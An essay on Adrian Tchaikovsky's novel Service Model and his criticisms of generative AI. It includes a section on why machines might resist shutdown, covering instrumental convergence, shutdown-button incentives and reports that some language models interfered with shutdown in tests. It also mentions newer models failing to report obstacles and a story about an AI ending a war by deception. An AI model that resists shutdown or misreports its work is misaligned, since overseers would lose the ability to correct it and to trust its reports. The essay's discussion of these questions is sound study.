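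GeekDad's description fits Diagnostics and the Library, but it is wrong about the collapse, because the influential five per cent meant to do harm. Library Journal's diagnosis overlooks the people who suffered first, whose problem was losing their jobs to robots rather than depending on them. Dawn comes closer. Its reviewer thinks the novel may be a warning against AI, but names greed as the main cause of the downfall.

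Still, Tchaikovsky lets the robots off too lightly. A rich man who needs human cooks, guards and valets can't let everyone else starve, and robots remove that constraint. The novel itself makes this point about robot soldiers, which were attractive because none would ever develop a conscience and refuse to shoot. Bad priorities caused the damage, but robots let people with those priorities abandon everyone else and stay comfortable, at least for a while. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Tchaikovsky, Adrian* calls the collapse an "indirect result" of the robots, which seems about right.

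Tchaikovsky's *Human Resources* (2025), a short story set years before the novel, makes it even harder to blame everything on bad priorities. Tim Stock is a trainee at an investment firm whose job is to tell colleagues that machines have replaced them. He returns from a conference to find the building empty of people. When he storms into the managing director's office to complain, it is covered in dust, because the firm dismissed the director three weeks earlier. Stock assumes he has survived only because he can't fire himself. The director's robot secretary corrects him, explaining that the machines need a human to watch them work, since otherwise they would have no point. Many people's selfish decisions led to this situation, but by the end nobody is left whose priorities anyone could change.

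### A mind made of tasks

Tchaikovsky told Bishop that fiction has tended to treat robots as people ever since *Rossum's Universal Robots*, the Czech play that introduced the word. He approached Uncharles the way he approaches a spider character, trying not to write a person in a costume. Uncharles has a queue of directives, and actions that wouldn't serve the queue don't occur to him. He can improvise a great deal within that limit, though he would say he doesn't really think at all.

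The narration stays close to Uncharles and describes everything in terms of tasks and computing. Mercki notes how often *Service Model* reminds readers that he cannot feel satisfaction or frustration, while showing that completing tasks keeps his processors from overloading and makes for a satisfactory existence. When someone mentions the killing, he explains that it causes a conflict between drives and memories that uses too much computing power. The Wonk replies that she has never heard a longer way of saying it upsets him. She also insists that they are friends, but he concedes only that he has sometimes allowed her to add a task to his queue.

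SciFi Mind's *Service Model by Adrian Tchaikovsky* takes such moments as signs of real agency and feeling. In the reviewer's best example, soon after the murder, Charles reasons that he should be allowed three or even five murders, because House retired a much cheaper kitchen robot only after it had broken its third plate. The reviewer sees a sense of fairness here. But a program could compare two thresholds for scrapping a robot without feeling that anything was unfair, and the joke is funny partly because Charles reasons so calmly.

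Bishop suggested that the close narration makes Uncharles's sentience unavoidable, a difficulty the birds' chapters also create in *Children of Memory*. Tchaikovsky agreed that more may be going on inside Uncharles than the robot admits. He said that even at the end it is "at least an open question" how far Uncharles is a thinking and sapient being and how far he is "simply sentient and following a complex logic chain". Tchaikovsky probably uses "sentient" here to mean that Uncharles takes in his surroundings and responds to them. If he meant that Uncharles can feel, he would be conceding what Uncharles most persistently denies.

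Tchaikovsky also objects to the stock figure of the "cold, calculating" machine. He told Nautilus that people thinking about AI fall back on ideas from 20 or 30 years ago, when emotion seemed separate from thought. He said research has since broken down that distinction, which fits his view that minds depend on bodies. He also rejected fiction's usual assumption that a mind without emotions must make terrible decisions.

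The two complaints are in tension, because if thinking needs emotion, an unemotional machine should think badly, much as fiction says. They can be reconciled by limiting the first to humans and other animals. Human brains evolved to use emotion in making decisions, and some people with damage to the front of the brain, who keep their intelligence but feel little about their choices, often manage their lives disastrously. A machine might do what emotion does in some other way. Uncharles seems to, since the overload he reports when someone brings up the murder interrupts his other tasks much as distress would interrupt a person's. The robots in *Service Model* do make terrible decisions, but generally because of what people told them to do.

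### Why a machine might resist the off switch

In the same interview, Tchaikovsky criticised the assumption that a truly intelligent machine would fight to stay on, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films. Evolution has given us a strong wish to live because animals that avoid death have more chances to leave offspring, but a machine has no such ancestry. He said you could build an enormously rich intellect that "wouldn't care a damn if you turned it off", and that it would want not to die only if someone had told it not to.

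The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already offered another reason in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). Suppose a robot's only goal is to win at chess. It can't win any games after someone switches it off. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to prevent it, even without a fear of death or an instruction to survive. The computer scientist Stuart Russell later made the same point about a robot sent for coffee, writing, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The reasoning applies to almost any goal that the machine can advance by continuing to run. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including survival.

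Omohundro can therefore accept everything Tchaikovsky says about evolution and still reject his conclusion, because they disagree about whether a machine would need to value its survival for its own sake.

Uncharles seems to be a good example of a robot willing to be destroyed. Tchaikovsky told Bishop that Uncharles several times finds it perfectly logical to let this happen. At Data Compression, he gets onto the conveyor belt because the crusher will end the torment of tasks he can't complete, and the Wonk has to pull him off. Yet Uncharles also makes long plans to find a new owner, whom he couldn't serve if he were crushed.

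Whether Uncharles keeps going or accepts being crushed depends on what his directives count as success. Let *p* be his chance of finding a new master, *V* the value of his service to that master, and *C* the burden of carrying unfinished tasks in the meantime. If being crushed has a value of zero, he should keep going whenever *pV* is greater than *C*. When *C* is zero, any chance of a job is enough, and he behaves like Omohundro's chess player. At Data Compression, *C* is high and *p* looks tiny, so he accepts the crusher. Once the Wonk finds him a possible job, *p* goes up and he sets off to look for it. He therefore values survival according to its use, as Omohundro would predict.

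Tchaikovsky is right that a thinking machine need not resist being shut down. If its goal is to finish one short job, or to obey whoever is in charge, it may have no reason to keep running. Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) proved that in certain kinds of simple environment, most possible goals are best served by keeping options open, and shutdown closes nearly all of them. But engineers don't pick goals at random, so the goals they choose may not be among them.

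But choosing a safe goal is difficult. Nate Soares and colleagues (2015) studied machines that get a reward for letting people shut them down. If the reward is too small, the machine has a reason to disable its shutdown button, and if it is too large, the machine has a reason to get someone to press it. Uncharles errs toward being shut down. He nearly has himself destroyed over a defect that was really God's hack, on the advice of a computer that couldn't examine him. Russell and others have suggested building machines that are unsure what people want, so that they treat a human's decision to switch them off as useful information. That wouldn't have helped at Data Compression, where no human was making the decision.

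In tests since 2025, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, apparently to finish a task, while others have complied. Tchaikovsky doesn't consider such systems AI, but Omohundro's argument applies to anything that plans towards a goal, whether or not it really thinks.

Uncharles comes close to making that argument himself. In a line quoted on Goodreads, which seems to come from the confrontation with God, he says the other robots need only consult their own logic to see that a robot in charge of its own body does its job better, whatever the job is. SuperSummary treats his break with God as a decision that no task or directive produced. But his explanation to the others suggests that a good valet could have reached the same decision by reasoning from his job description.

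## His comments on generative AI, 2023 to 2026

Tchaikovsky leaves open whether Uncharles thinks, but he is sure ChatGPT does not. Interviewers began asking him about generative AI within months of ChatGPT's release, and over three years his answers went from alarmed to contemptuous.

### From alarm to contempt

On The Ezra Klein Show in February 2023, Tchaikovsky called it a "profoundly scary time" to be a writer or a designer. He and Klein discussed whether human creativity differs from a machine's problem-solving, and whether AI could use up the original ideas left for people. They brought up Spider Robinson's story "Melancholy Elephants" (1982), in which a campaigner opposes perpetual copyright because the supply of possible melodies is finite.

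The alarm was reasonable. Four days before the episode came out, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions because people had sent it about 500 chatbot-written stories that month. When the Society of Authors, a British writers' union, surveyed its members in early 2024, 26 per cent of illustrators and 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI.

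In May 2023, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, interviewed Tchaikovsky for Behind the Tech, partly about what ChatGPT would do to science fiction novels. His fullest statement came a year later, when Samuel Arbesman interviewed him for Lux Capital. By then he was mostly attacking the claim that these systems are intelligent. He said companies were selling them as something they are not, which made it harder to talk about strong AI, his term for a machine that really thinks.

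In 2025 he told Nautilus that the rise of the "tech bros" had changed his attitude to technology in general. In *Interview with Adrian Tchaikovsky (SHROUD)* (Munro, 2026), he made a newer argument, that a language model removes the part of reading and writing that matters. Later in 2026 he told Knych's group that some of the claims made for such models were close to fraud.

His view of the companies hardened, but his account of how the systems work hardly changed between 2024 and 2026, even though the systems changed a great deal. He has nothing against artificial minds as such. Munro reminded him that, given the choice of any being in speculative fiction, he had picked a Mind, one of the benevolent ship AIs in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. Tchaikovsky replied that the gap between such fiction and today's AI is "as big as the human imagination".

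### Prediction and thought

Tchaikovsky told Arbesman that a generative model is "an algorithmic prediction routine" that seems intelligent only because it has "a very, very good output interface". He told Munro that there is no thought involved, "just an exercise in probability".

A language model does work by prediction. To answer a question, it calculates the probability of each possible next piece of text, picks one, and repeats. But a weather forecast also uses probability, and the program that produces it still has to model the atmosphere. So the question is how a language model arrives at its probabilities.

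*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, examines the internal workings of one version of the company's language model, Claude. The researchers gave it a sentence to complete with the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude activated an internal representation of Texas and used that to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with the one for California, the answer changed to Sacramento, whereas a model parroting a memorised answer would still have produced Austin.

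They also had Claude finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it planned a few words ahead. Before starting the second line, it activated "rabbit" as a possible last word, then wrote a line ending with it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

Another of their experiments fits Tchaikovsky's view better. Claude added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path while working out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. It had learned to add and had separately learned how people explain addition, and that second skill is much like the parroting he complains of. The researchers also warned that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

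"No thought" is therefore too strong, if thought includes combining facts and planning ahead. None of this shows that Claude feels anything. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, compared AI systems with the main scientific theories of consciousness and concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate, though it found no obvious technical barrier to building one. Tchaikovsky told Munro that there is nothing "sapient" behind a language model's human manner. That is a claim about reasoning, so evidence can count against it much more easily than against a claim that nothing there is "sentient".

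### A dead end?

When Arbesman suggested that the technology might be a "cul-de-sac", Tchaikovsky agreed. He said these systems lack a basic logical coherence that we can observe even in animals very different from us. His example was that they could not work out that if one person is another's child, the second is the first's parent.

He may have been thinking of a real weakness, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity child only 33 per cent of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but often couldn't name her son. But this is a failure of recall. Berglund and colleagues noted that a model can easily make the inference if the first fact is in its prompt. People have a milder form of the same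 trouble when they try to say the alphabet backwards.

Animals are a poor comparison here. Murray Sidman and colleagues (1982) taught rhesus monkeys and baboons to choose one symbol on seeing another, then reversed the roles of the two symbols. The animals did not apply what they had learned to the reversed task, but young children did.

Tchaikovsky did praise one kind of AI, the problem-solving algorithm that finds an answer no human would have thought of, and said we are "direly in need" of such answers. He treated these algorithms as separate from generative models, but the two had already begun to merge. In late 2023, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published FunSearch, in which a language model writes small programs and an ordinary program scores them and sends the best back for improvement. It beat mathematicians' best solution to a well-known puzzle about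 arranging points so that no three lie in a line. From 2024, companies also trained language models heavily on problems with checkable answers, rewarding them for getting the answer right, which goes well beyond imitating text.

Mathematical results from 2026 refute the claim of a dead end. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. The earlier record for a whole year was four. Counterexamples, which might need less insight than proofs, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

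One of these results counts against Tchaikovsky's remark to Arbesman that a model finds "the thing that people say to that question" and repeats it. For decades mathematicians have asked how fast the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers must grow as *n* increases. Many expected the answer to be about *n*², so a model that only repeated what people say would have given that answer. In November 2026, however, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the true figure is about *n*^2.25, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

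Companies built the AI systems of 2026 on top of language models, so the approach Tchaikovsky considered a dead end led to them. He could answer that they are a different kind of machine from those he was criticising in 2024, and he would be partly right, since the later training matters a lot.

Arbesman had raised a related worry in 2024, that whenever AI solves a problem, people decide the problem never needed intelligence. Tchaikovsky replied that researchers had badly underestimated how hard it is to make something that thinks, and that the makers of generative models had decided, "Well, let's not, and say that we did." But the failures he then listed were of performance, such as bad logic and false facts. AI now reasons well enough to settle famous problems. He can still maintain that it doesn't think, but he needs a reason that doesn't depend on its mistakes.

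### Vibes

Tchaikovsky's claims about the people who use these systems are better supported. He said humans are "pre-hacked" to respond to anything that pretends to be human, citing the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, recalled that his secretary had watched him write the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

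Later research supports him. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 Americans and found that 67 per cent thought ChatGPT might have some degree of conscious experience. People who used it more tended to attribute more experience to it. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once. The manner of the machine's replies made a large difference, as Tchaikovsky would expect. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers had told it to play a particular character. They picked GPT-4o, which had no character to play, 21 per cent of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA (23 per cent).

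He also told Arbesman that science fiction had always imagined AI as something like Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who is logical and accurate but bad with people, whereas the AI we got is "100% vibes". This was a good joke and fairly apt in 2024, but it is less apt now because newer models are good both at reasoning accurately and at dealing with people. Science fiction had also not quite always imagined AI that way. Tchaikovsky could think of only one exception, a machine in one of William Gibson's novels that assembles haunting boxes of odds and ends. Stanisław Lem, whose *Solaris* he mentioned twice in the interview, had also written in *The Cyberiad* (1965) about a machine that composes poems on demand, to the despair of human poets.

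Gibson's machine matters to Tchaikovsky because the boxes it makes as art seem to speak to the soul, while he finds real AI art and prose "incredibly humdrum". Arbesman asked whether readers might be reading meaning into the boxes, just as people read a mind into ELIZA. Tchaikovsky conceded that Gibson leaves this open and that his own reading might be a personal response. This is awkward for him because it means that being moved by a work is poor evidence of a mind behind it.

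Being bored by a work isn't good evidence against one either, and many readers are not bored. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) showed ordinary readers poems by famous poets alongside ChatGPT's imitations. The readers did slightly worse than chance at telling them apart, and on average they rated the imitations higher. Porter and Machery suspect that the imitations were easier to understand. A poem can still be humdrum if it is popular and easy to understand.

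His other description of AI art, "a vast triumph of quantity over any quality", explains how he can find the output worthless and still be frightened by it. The number of chatbot-written stories, rather than their quality, forced *Clarkesworld* to close to submissions, because nobody had time to read them all.

### Guessing with confidence

Tchaikovsky's most frequent complaint, which is behind his phrase "answer-shaped objects", is that a language model will generate a made-up answer rather than "I don't know". He told Arbesman that it will give you made-up recipes for poisonous mushrooms. This was only a slight exaggeration, as in 2023 the New York Mycological Society warned people against foraging guides on Amazon that appeared to be AI-written, because a mistake in one could kill a reader.

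In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, agreed that language models guess and explained why. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a model that has seen one only once has little basis for an answer. Later training could teach it to admit uncertainty, but most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with any chance of being right will therefore score higher on average by guessing. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests are training them to guess when they should admit uncertainty.

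Kalai and colleagues proposed taking points off for errors. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average. This is above zero only when *p* is more than 75 per cent, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above that level.

When OpenAI announced the paper, it compared two of its models on a test of obscure facts. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions and got 75 per cent wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong, while answering almost as many correctly. Such programs even have an internal signal for when they lack information, which Tchaikovsky assumed they did not have. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude declines by default, and that a familiar name switches this default off. Claude tends to invent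 things when a name is familiar but it has little other information about the person.

Newer models still have the fault he describes. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than their predecessor did.

Tchaikovsky suspects that marketing departments prefer the word "hallucinations" because it implies a mind. The word may well suit them, but they didn't coin it. By 2000, computer scientists were using it as a term of praise for programs that fill in missing detail in blurred pictures of faces.

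### The damage to strong AI

In 2024 Tchaikovsky predicted that generative AI would set research on strong AI back by 10 to 15 years. He expected the bubble to burst when investors realised they weren't getting real intelligence, and thought researchers would then need a new vocabulary because the term "AI" would be tainted. In 2025 he changed the estimate to 10 or 20 years and added that worthwhile projects were already losing their funding to "that sort of nonsense".

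Disappointment with AI had a similar effect in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. Governments and companies cut funding, and for years afterwards many researchers preferred to call their work machine learning or informatics. But the bubble had not burst by December 2026. If it does, investors might give up on AI because they paid too much for it rather than because it can't reason.

The complaint about funding is more plausible, since a researcher with an unfashionable idea has to compete with language-model research for money, computers and students. But the boom has also paid for hybrid systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), for instance, paired a language model with an old-fashioned logic program and solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems. Tchaikovsky's estimate also depends on strong AI coming from a different approach, because if it comes from the current one, the boom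 has brought it closer.

### What the machine leaves out

Munro mentioned that the broadcaster Adrian Chiles had used ChatGPT to summarise Tchaikovsky's plots in 50 words each, and that some TikTok book reviewers apparently read only AI summaries. Tchaikovsky called reviewing from a summary "spectacularly pointless". He said the AI industry is about product, whereas reading and writing are process, "the very thing the LLM is cutting out of the equation".

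This is his best argument, because it would hold even if the machines became brilliant. A perfect summary of *Children of Time* would not give anyone the experience of following a spider's thoughts for 600 pages. The argument applies less well to writing that people read only for the result. Nobody misses the process when a machine translates boiler instructions.

His research for *Children of Strife* illustrates this. He normally asks an expert for exactly the facts he wants, which he considers by far the most efficient method. This time he couldn't reach the leading authority on mantis shrimp behaviour, who had retired about a week before the research began, so he read 40 years of the man's papers instead and learned things he would never have known to ask about. He told Munro that mantis shrimps recognise one another as individuals, fight ritual contests and can even lie. A chatbot would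 have been quicker than reading the papers, but like the expert it would mainly have answered the questions he already had.

Some experimental evidence supports this too. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues had three groups, 54 people in all, write essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or neither. In the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups. The study was small, and its results may not apply to writing novels.

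Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists have since made much the same argument in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding it.

### Who has the technology

Tchaikovsky's political complaint is that the wrong people are in charge. He told Knych's group that fewer people than ever now hold more power than ever, and that they have it because they would stop at nothing to get it. He thinks certain oligarchs would rather found a grim colony on Mars than restore the Earth because they could own Mars. He portrays them unsubtly in *Children of Strife* as five terraformers, dreadful people who stumble on a marvellous way of making living worlds and ruin it. In *Shroud*, companies keep their space crews frozen until they need someone's skills,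 and may never wake an employee who makes a mistake. He told Munro that this is why nobody should hand a space programme to "techbro billionaires".

This complaint fits poorly with his others, and his case against the companies would be stronger if he took their technology more seriously. If generative AI were only an expensive parrot, the companies would be selling a bad product and would lose much of their power when customers noticed. If it can do a growing share of skilled work, they have far more power than he supposes.

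Tchaikovsky told Arbesman that our technological society is 200 or 300 years old and that he doubts it will last as long again. He blamed not AI but people who chase short-term profit until money is worthless. He believes we can still escape collapse, but only through serious upheaval, and he pointed to medieval cathedrals as proof that people can work on projects they will never see finished.

The British government has asked for his help in thinking about such dangers. He contributed to *Creative Futures*, a Flame Tree Publishing collection that grew out of a Ministry of Defence project. *Science fiction prepares military for complex and unpredictable future of technology* (2026), from the ministry's research laboratory, Dstl, lists AI that makes life-and-death decisions and wars between autonomous machines among the book's themes. Coventry University (2026) describes a story by the editor,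 Allen Stroud, in which an AI ends a war by deceiving both sides and perhaps murdering people until everyone is too frightened to keep fighting.

Tchaikovsky told Knych's group that the organisers wanted to know what they should be worrying about but weren't. Writers attended sessions on subjects such as the environment, the economy and social technology. He said that in such projects he cares less about how an invention works than about who would have access to it and what would follow. He didn't describe his own stories, but he said the one that most interested the ministry was now free to read online. He added that since he wrote it, the world had moved closer to it than he would have liked.
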